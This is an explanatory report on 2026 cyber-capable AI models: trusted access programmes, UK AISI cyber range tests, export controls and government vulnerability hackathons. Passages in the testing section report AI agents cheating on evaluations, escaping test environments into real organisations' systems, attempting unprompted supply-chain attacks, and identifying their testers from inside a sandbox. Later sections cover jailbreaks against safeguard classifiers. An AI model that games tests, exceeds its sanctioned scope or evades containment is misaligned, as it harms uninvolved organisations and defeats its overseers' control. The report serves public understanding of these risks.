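# Who gets to use AI models that can carry out cyber attacks: trusted access programmes, government testing and export controls

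## Why access to these models became a matter of state

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 some of these models became cyber-capable, meaning they can find flaws in software, write working code that exploits them, or carry out a many-step intrusion into a computer network with little human help. On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to release it to the public. Since then developers and governments have been deciding, case by case, who may use the strongest models, on what terms, and who may withdraw them.

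Developers run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. Government institutes test models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where attacks do no real damage. US agencies have sought to examine some models before release. In June, the Commerce Department held two of Anthropic's models under an export order for nineteen days.

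### Flaws, exploits and the people who look for them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something the owner never intended. For example, a hotel's electronic locks might still accept the card of a guest who checked out yesterday. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw, which here means an old card and the knowledge of which doors it opens. Until the hotel or the lock's maker notices the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because the people who could fix it have had zero days to do so. The fix is called a patch, and it protects only the hotels that install it.

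Defenders have to find a flaw in software before they can repair it, and they often write an exploit to prove that the flaw is real, so a model that helps them will also help an intruder. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, described this double use four months before Mythos in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), which also showed how quickly its models were improving. On capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into practice systems to retrieve a hidden token, their scores rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November.

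Attackers and defenders with equal skill do not get equal results. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* points out that organisations have for years taken weeks or months to install patches, while an AI system could turn a newly found flaw into an attack within minutes or hours. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws, because writing an exploit took an expert's time. The article argues that Mythos is new more because it can exploit flaws without a human operator than because it can find them. If exploits stop requiring much expert time, the historical figure will be a poor guide to the future. Anthropic's figure of thousands of serious vulnerabilities found by Mythos is the company's own count, though the UK's AI Security Institute separately judged the model a step up from its predecessors.

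### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. They can also share or copy the weights, and the developer cannot take them back, just as a studio cannot take back a film it has sold on disc. If the developer instead keeps the weights and offers the model as an online service, it can withdraw access at any time, as a streaming company can with a film.

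Developers can download open-weight models, run them on their own machines and adapt them (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). A hosted model stays on the computers of its developer or a cloud provider and answers over the internet, so the provider can check who is using it, keep records and close accounts. Trusted access depends on hosting because, once the weights have been published or stolen, the model's developer can't cut off people who have a copy.

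Theft of the models is a current concern. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report of 4 December, in which two unnamed people said the leading American laboratories were at or just below the third of five security levels set by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Reuters could not verify the report.

Governments have begun to treat access to a model's weights and code differently from access to a hosted service. China's draft export rules of October would restrict transfers of model weights and source code above certain thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Shivam notes that the Chinese commerce ministry has said the rules would not cover access to certain AI services through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American order of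 June, by contrast, applied to a hosted service.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to refuse, redirect or report dangerous requests to a hosted model. Anthropic's Fable 5, which went on general sale in June, is built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, to which access is restricted. When Fable 5's filters flag a request about hacking, a weaker model answers instead. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

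Safeguards are only partly effective. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got through. OpenAI also applies a stricter limit to accounts it rates as higher risk, so what the model will do depends partly on who is asking, even before any government intervenes.

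### From a company's choice to a public question

Developers were restricting access long before Mythos. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 so that people could study each version before the next came out. The company set the terms then, and it worried mostly about disinformation. By mid-2026 the US government was using the restricted models, wanted to review them, and had cut off access to them for a few weeks.

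States take an interest partly because break-ins harm people who never chose to use an AI model. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) mentions that an AI-powered hack left some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions down for days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026) lists the Canadian government and the European Commission among other recent targets of AI-assisted attacks. "AI-assisted" can cover anything from a better phishing email to a largely automated intrusion, and attackers do not necessarily need a withheld model. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model against about thirty organisations and succeeded in only a handful of cases.

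Official estimates of the danger have still risen. On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In December Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British enterprise networks on their own. He did not claim that they could reliably defeat any well-defended organisation.

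The other reason is that an organisation with early access to a cyber-capable model can look for its own security flaws before an attacker with a comparable model does, while others have to wait. Just Security raised concerns in the spring about the schools, hospitals and utilities that could not afford modern defences and were not in the first programmes. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate.

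At that point a model starts to become national security infrastructure, a service that defence and essential systems come to depend on, much like the electricity supply. Who receives it and whether it can be cut off then become public questions. Access was cut off on 12 June, when the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company saw no clean way to comply, so it suspended everyone's access. RUSI's lesson for allies was that they could lose a frontier model overnight.

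The think tank is uneasy about this development, which it calls securitisation. In security studies, the term means that officials recast an issue as an existential threat and so move it to a small circle with exceptional powers. The think tank accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention, but it objects that a few people now decide who gets access, using criteria that nobody outside can see. It also argues that excitement over the newest models draws effort away from routine, effective measures such as proper authentication. Secrecy is defensible because a published test would show attackers what the agencies look for, but it also leaves a company or an ally with little way to contest the result.

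### Who does what

Three American developers matter most here. Anthropic makes the Claude models and runs Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to check important software. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that in September OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level on the company's own risk scale. Google also develops frontier models and is a founding partner in Glasswing, so it can use a competitor's model for defence.

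The government side is more crowded. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organisation that places technical specialists in federal offices, set out the American agencies' roles as they stood in June:

- The Commerce Department houses two bodies with very different powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its AI work had centred on chips and the machines that make them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
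- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects classified and military networks. Under the June executive order its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs cyber defence for most of the civilian federal government and coordinates security guidance across 16 sectors of critical infrastructure. It had lost about a third of its staff in a year.
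- The Treasury, which looks after the security of the financial sector, leads a new clearinghouse for finding software flaws and distributing patches.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a small White House office, reportedly drafted much of the order. It later joined the NSA and CISA in a warning about AI and encryption, which The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) describes.

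In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models, often before launch, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on their defences. The two worked together on the cyber range used in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In China, the Ministry of Commerce keeps the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence.

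An agency's formal role has not reliably predicted its influence. The executive order gave Commerce only a consulting role, through its standards institute, and gave BIS no task. Ten days later the department issued the most forceful measure of the year. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the order's review as voluntary and short of licensing, with details due by 1 August. Four days after that deadline, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and the companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

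### The events of 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release | Just Security |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for general use | RUSI |
| 12 June | The Commerce Secretary orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | RUSI |
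| 22 June | Five Eyes agencies issue a joint warning on AI and cyber risk | NSA |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions; access returns the next day | Anthropic's announcement |
| 5 August | Press report of secret safety measures under discussion between the White House and AI firms | Tucker |
| 3 September | OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra | Mathrubhumi |
| 16 October | China publishes draft export controls on AI technologies | ChinaTalk |
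| 1 December | AISI reports that two OpenAI models have solved its hardest cyber range | AISI |
| 2 December | ONCD, the NSA and CISA warn that frontier models affect the security of some cryptography | The Paypers |
| 4 December | The Financial Times reports that the leading laboratories are exposed to state-backed hackers | Daily Sabah |

The Chinese draft would require licences for more technologies than it would ban from export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 prohibitions and 26 licensing restrictions across 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The public consultation ran until 15 November, but a duty to register exports of the listed technologies in advance took effect immediately.

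In their December warning on cryptography, the agencies saw real implications for the systems that protect communications but found no immediate and widespread threat.

These events leave five questions open. What does a test on a simulated network measure, and how much of the result carries over to a real one? Who do the developers allow to use their restricted models, and what do those users receive? Does the company or a government agency decide who gets access, and can anyone else examine the reasons? What law allows a government to cut off a service that runs on a company's own computers, when its executive order on the subject disclaims any power to license? How long does withholding a model help? On the last question, Haigh's rough estimate is that open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's will appear during 2027.

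## How governments test a model's ability to attack, and test their own networks with it

The phrase "stress test" covers two very different activities. A government institute may grade a model's ability to attack, using a network that exists only for the test. Or a department may use a model to find flaws in its own software so that it can fix them.

A government has reason to worry about who can use a model that scores high on tests of its ability to attack. If the model finds many flaws to fix in the government's own networks, that is a reason to give more defenders access to it. Britain ran both kinds of test in 2026 and published a good deal about each.

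### From single puzzles to whole networks

AISI began testing cyber skills in 2023 by asking models questions in chat. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it then moved to capture-the-flag challenges and later to simulated multi-step attacks. Two years before Mythos, the best models could barely manage beginner challenges. No model completed an expert challenge until April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

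AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 around the end of April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 an expert score of 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The two published figures for Mythos differ from each other by more than this 2.8-point gap, so the gap is poor evidence of which model is more dangerous.

Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of actions across several machines, which takes human experts hours, days or weeks. A speaker in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* also criticised the challenges as unrealistic and too simple, with little to represent defenders watching the network. AISI therefore built whole networks for models to attack.

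### How a range test works

Testers first build a simulated network, called a range. AISI says experts make its early ranges by arranging simulated machines, services and flaws into a chain that starts where an intruder first has access. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. A full attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

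The testers then connect the model to software that lets it type commands and read the results. They give it a goal and a budget of tokens, which are fragments of text, often short words or parts of words. The budget limits how much the model can read and write before the run ends. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. In later research, AISI found that raising the limit changes both individual models' scores and how fast the most capable models appear to be improving, so range scores are comparable only if the models had comparable budgets.

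Before the run, AISI switches off the developer's cyber filters. It says it can do this as a trusted testing partner, and that it wants to see what the model can do without safeguards. Public users do not receive the model in this state, but measuring it is still sensible because filters sometimes fail and someone who stole the weights could run the model without them.

Finally, the testers repeat the run, since the same model acts differently each time. They record how often it reaches the goal and the average number of steps it completes. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

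A small improvement in a model can sharply increase the number of runs it finishes. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time and cannot retry will finish the whole chain in about 3% of runs. At 99% per step, it will finish in about 72%. Real models can retry, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why AISI also reports the average number of steps completed.

Testers also have to check how a model reached the goal. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model can earn a score without showing the skill being tested. The institute has since released a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the full record. This checking takes time when a single run produces tens of millions of tokens.

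Other models soon caught up with the April result. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten runs, according to Digital Watch. In May AISI tested a version of Mythos Preview saved later in the model's development. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The April version had failed on Cooling Tower, getting stuck in the ordinary office network and never reaching the industrial equipment.

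Ten runs is a small sample, so a model that finishes three of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the April and May versions of Mythos both had a true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished it before. By then AISI was building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

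### Zero Energy

Engadget reported that Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges, took five months to build and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range simulates a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC helped to review its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) stresses that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that, unlike in the earlier range, its builders did not plant a way in.

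According to Help Net Security, the network has separate sections for corporate work, management and research, each with its own system of accounts and permissions. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and automated software looks for malicious activity. The models started on a machine that could reach the network, but they had no login details. AISI gave them only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and prove it by recovering the stored form of the main administrator's password.

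AISI tested three OpenAI models on the range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time and cost per solve | Source |
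|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | Not given | AISI |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not given | Digital Watch |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not given | ARY News |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not given | ARY News |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | Mathur |
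| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 | Mathur; Help Net Security |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 | Mathur; Help Net Security |

A model that succeeded four times in five would complete twelve runs in a row only about 7% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain these results. The newer Astra also took about a third of its predecessor's time and cost well under half as much. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

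The dollar figures cover only the cost of using the model. An attacker would still have to gain a first foothold in a real organisation, as AISI points out, and then evade its defenders or act faster than they can respond.

The models also formed hypotheses about how the hardened services behaved, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range. Partly for that reason, the institute treats its results as a minimum. It thinks the models could do more with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding them.

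AISI's caveats are substantial, and several of them made the range easier than a well-run network:

- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion.
- The testers turned off one set of Windows security features, including a protection for stored credentials, because it did not work well on simulated machines.
- The systems had only the patches available before September 2026.
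- A fault in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face outwards.

AISI had intended the models to start outside the network, but because of the router fault they started with some access already, which security specialists call assumed compromise. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do inside a network but weak evidence of how well they can enter one. AISI plans to isolate the next version of the range better and to run it from both starting positions.

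Other differences from real life are harder to assess. Zero Energy is small, has no real users and runs entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. It also lacks the old, half-forgotten equipment that accumulates in a real company. Attackers often benefit from careless users and forgotten machines, so in these respects the range may have been harder to attack than a typical target. Peter Haigh of the NCSC also said that the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

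Haigh argued in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the pace of progress changes the risk for every organisation, although he did not take the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days and to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

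The private security company Irregular found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, though a less dramatic one than on Zero Energy, where the scores were 0% and 100%. Irregular tests models on real software and hardware as well as on simulations. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 17% to 39% on "Hard" challenges and from 14% to 63% on "Easy" ones. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. A range with one final goal exaggerates the difference between a model that narrowly fails and one that narrowly succeeds, while Irregular's graded challenges also show how much the models still cannot do.

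### Why testers need the developers' help

An institute can download and test an open-weight model without asking anyone, but to test a hosted model it needs the developer to give it access and let it switch off the filters. AISI has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. It extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced work with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

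CAISI, the American institute, also relies on voluntary agreements. According to AISI, the two institutes agreed in April 2024, when both had different names, to test models jointly and to share access, research and staff. Later that year they ran joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber skills.

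Testing that depends on voluntary access can be interrupted. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had blocked foreign institutes from testing the latest American models until AISI resumed work in October. Such interruptions leave gaps in the public comparison of models. The first Zero Energy results cover only one developer, although AISI expects to test others.

### Turning the models on government systems

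The UK government has also used frontier models to look for flaws in its own software. Its Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science ministry, ran weekly hackathons where teams from nine public bodies scanned their published source code. According to the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, participants recorded 407 findings in a month and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, excluding the cost of their time.

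The centre started with public code because departments had checked it before publication and could therefore send it to an American company's model with little further review. The government encourages departments to publish new code, and attackers can read it too.

The serious findings included weaknesses that could have let an outsider bypass a login, see private data or run code on a government machine. One affected the automated tools behind a major digital service and could have exposed the credentials those tools use. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

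The departments already knew about some of the problems the models found and had other controls in place to contain them. The teams also had to discard false alarms, which the models produced faster than people could check. One team passed each piece of code through six stages, with a later stage challenging the conclusions of the one before, and a person still checked every line of the result. Another team ran conventional scanning tools first and gave their output to the model as leads. The models were particularly good at following a weakness from one service into another, which traditional scanners cannot do.

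The Cabinet Office's later announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), reports that two pilots identified and addressed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. This does not conflict with the figure of 407, which covers only the hackathons. The announcement gives less detail about the larger total, and elsewhere it calls the flaws "potential" vulnerabilities.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the time taken to fix identified weaknesses had fallen from 50 days to eight. In remarks quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, he credited the government's central vulnerability-monitoring service and did not attribute the improvement to the hackathons or to frontier models. Faster repair may well matter more than faster discovery. The hackathon teams found that prioritising, reviewing and writing patches still depended on people, and that too many findings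 could overwhelm those people.

AISI has run a similar exercise on its own research platform. One frontier model found that an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data by combining five weaknesses. AISI put the cost of that discovery at under £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. Its engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The ranges measure something close to this ability to combine weaknesses, so the case is some evidence that skills shown on the ranges carry over to real systems.

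### Doubts about the claims for Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, outsiders could check very little of what the company said, including its count of thousands of vulnerabilities. The blog post *AI cyber capabilities cross the 32 step attack line* contrasts that claim with results from AISI, a government laboratory. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so in April the institute would not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

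AISI's later tests do not confirm Anthropic's count of vulnerabilities. A range measures whether a model can work its way through a network, and a model could do this very well without having found thousands of flaws in widely used software. The hackathons are more relevant to Anthropic's claim because they used real code, and they showed that models can find real flaws cheaply. But the UK government concluded from them that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well when people carefully design the process around them. If that holds more widely, Anthropic's count could be accurate but depend as much on its engineers' methods as on any ability particular to Mythos.

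It now seems less doubtful that models can attack defended systems. By December, models could take over a network much better protected than The Last Ones, though no one was actively defending it. Both successful models came from OpenAI, so the result supports the general warning that accompanied Mythos more than any claim about Mythos itself. Infosecurity Magazine described the Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, which may be true, but the article compares results from two different ranges.

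GPT-5.5 achieved similar scores to Mythos within weeks, and AISI saw this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos may still have been reasonable in early April, when no other model had finished The Last Ones, but by May at least one competitor had the capability that Anthropic was restricting.

### When a test reaches real organisations

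A realistic test requires removing a capable model's usual filters, then giving it a harmful goal and plenty of time. If the barriers around the test fail, the testers have released a model that may be able to attack real systems.

AI models broke into real systems during tests several times in 2026. Anthropic's models breached three organisations. In July two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, got out of a cyber test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. People responding to the break-in asked AI models for help, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. SANS, a security training organisation, thought defenders should pay particular attention to these refusals.

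AISI says it had an incident of its own on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving one of its testing systems and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The agents had taken what the institute calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A later investigation concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack on software or services that other organisations rely on) without being told to.

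There had been warnings before the incidents. In April AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program. Despite the countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. In September, after the incidents, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This tendency is separate from skill, so two models with the same range score could differ greatly in how likely they are to go beyond their instructions.

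Testers can reduce the danger by cutting off internet access, but this makes the test less realistic. AISI had connected its July runs to the internet because a capable human attacker would be online, but it ran Zero Energy offline. An attacker's model could look up documentation or fetch tools during an intrusion, so the Astra results may understate what such a model could do. AISI described its security changes on 1 October and acknowledged that work remained.

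Detection is also uneven. AISI noticed its own problem during the run, but Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security told Infosecurity Magazine that it took months for anyone to detect and disclose an OpenAI agent's presence in Australia's Medicare portal. A government institute that holds unfiltered models is one place where a serious AI incident could begin. The UK government now plans rules for reporting such incidents and near misses, and is working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

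### Range scores as grounds for restricting a model

Success on a range is much stronger evidence than failure. Some developers argue that a model is safe because it cannot do serious harm even if someone tries to misuse it. AISI published a template for these "inability" arguments in 2024. OpenAI could not credibly make that argument for either Astra model after Zero Energy. It would have to rely on its safeguards, monitoring and control over who has an account.

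A model may fail a run because of a small budget, poor supporting software or bad luck. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but it was one of two models that reached Hugging Face's systems. The other model was more capable and may have done most of the work. Still, a government would have been wrong to clear Sol based on its range score.

A high score also does not show how dangerous the public version of a model is, because AISI tests with the filters off. The public version's danger depends on how often its safeguards fail and whether the developer notices when they do. OpenAI's figures suggest that Astra's safeguards stop most misuse attempts in its tests, and the company says it has also widened its monitoring of high-risk users. To justify keeping even the filtered version from the public, a government would need evidence that these measures are inadequate.

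It would also need to know what attackers can already do. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Restricting a model achieves less when another developer offers something similar or when a comparable open-weight model is only months away. Restriction also disadvantages defenders, to a degree that may vary by task. If many models scan code about equally well, a department that cannot get the strongest one may lose little when scanning code. It could lose more when it wants to test a whole network for the kind of combined weakness that AISI found on its own platform.

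A test score can become a legal or administrative threshold only after someone fixes the test conditions, because the same model can pass or fail depending on its token budget, its starting position and how recently the machines it attacks were patched. AISI publishes enough of these conditions for others to debate them. The US threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, so outsiders cannot check which conditions it assumes.

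## Trusted access programmes: who is admitted and what they receive

A developer that runs a trusted access programme checks who applicants are and what work they do. It gives those it approves a stronger or less restricted model, monitors how they use it, and can withdraw their access.

In a staged release, such as that of GPT-2 in 2019, everyone is due to get the model, but some get it later than others. A trusted access programme can restrict a model indefinitely. When Anthropic announced its programme in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally, although it hoped to offer models of that class widely once it had better safeguards.

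Users must be verified to get trusted access, so it isn't simply a paid tier either. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* gives the same price for both models, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anyone can buy Fable, but only verified users can buy Mythos.

Trusted access rests on a contract with a company, and the company sets the conditions and decides whether a user has broken them. A government licence, by contrast, is a legal permission, and acting without one is an offence. The difference has become less clear in the top tier of Anthropic's programme, where the US government now helps review applicants.

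### Matching models to defenders

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, describe differential access as a strategy of shaping who can use cyber-capable models so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. A framework that policy researchers wrote for AI developers in 2025 divides the strategy into three approaches, which become stricter as models become more dangerous:

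- **Promote Access** suits lower-risk models. The developer releases the model openly, or encourages defenders to adopt it through early access and subsidies.
- **Manage Access** suits models of middling risk. The developer vets users and sorts them into tiers, with fewer safeguards for those it trusts more.
- **Deny by Default** suits the most dangerous models, such as one that would give a poorly funded criminal group the skills of a state. Only a few defenders get in, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do.

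The choice depends first on what the model can do. The researchers suggest a scale, based on AISI's, that runs from no cyber skill (level 0) to the skill of a well-resourced state (level 6). If a model scores 2 in one area and 5 in another, the developer should base the choice on the 5.

Access also depends on the defender's maturity and criticality. Maturity is how secure an organisation already is and how readily it could use a new model. Criticality is how much other people would suffer if someone broke into its systems. A company that makes a widely used operating system scores high on both, so the researchers would give it access early.

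A power utility scores high on criticality but often low on maturity. Its control systems may be decades old and cut off from outside networks, and its staff may have little experience with AI. The researchers advise developers to also consider the companies that make the utility's equipment, monitor its networks and test its defences, because those companies could adopt a model sooner. Under Deny by Default, the utility might never use the model itself. A government or another operator could use it to attack the utility's systems, with the utility's agreement, and share the findings.

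It is harder to decide what access a small hospital should get. Its patients depend on it, but it may not meet even the baseline for advanced access, which includes a record of resolving security incidents and some way to oversee how staff use the model. A lone IT administrator would probably gain more from help with everyday security than from a tool that writes exploits. The most practical option is probably to give access to a security company that serves many hospitals and can spread the cost of using the model safely.

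Freelance security researchers may be highly skilled, but they do not run anything that society depends on. The paper calls them "force multipliers" because they find flaws in software that many others use. They would get access after the critical organisations. Because they are numerous and hard to oversee, they would also be among the first to lose access if a new model were much more capable.

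If an attacker steals a restricted model or builds a similar one, defenders who never had access will be unprepared for it. The researchers call this drawback of strict control an "offensive overhang".

### Project Glasswing

Glasswing began close to Deny by Default. Anthropic chose the members, who could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. This could include penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission.

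Published counts of the members differ mainly because some include Anthropic. The launch announcement names twelve organisations, including Anthropic. The eleven outside partners are Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The total is a little over 50, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports as "about 50".

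On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more partners, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tomolia, 2026) puts the new total at roughly 200, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) gives a similar total of "more than 200 companies and governments". SiliconANGLE, citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, were among those admitted.

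Anthropic promised the members up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. An equal split among the original 50 or so would have given each nearly $2 million, though the company did not say it would split the credits equally. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so a large search for flaws could become expensive.

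Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It used the word "kingmakers", which seems fair because during those months a security company with access could offer customers something its competitors could not.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. The two differ only in their classifiers, the separate AI systems that inspect requests for signs of misuse. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, also go to Opus. Mythos 5 answers the hacking requests itself.

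The design lets the public use nearly all of a strong model's abilities without waiting for the developer to train a safer one. Anthropic found that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and it acknowledged tuning them strictly enough to catch some harmless requests. That figure is an average across all users, so a security analyst who regularly asks about attacks could expect far more interruptions.

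The weakness is that the dangerous abilities remain in the public product, so anyone who gets past the classifiers has access to abilities close to those of Mythos. Anthropic ran an external bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, and in more than 1,000 hours participants found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request. But AISI made progress towards one during brief testing. Anthropic thinks ruling out such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them.

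Partly for this reason, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on the two models for 30 days. When an attack is spread over many conversations, each request may look harmless on its own, and the company can only connect them if it still has the records.

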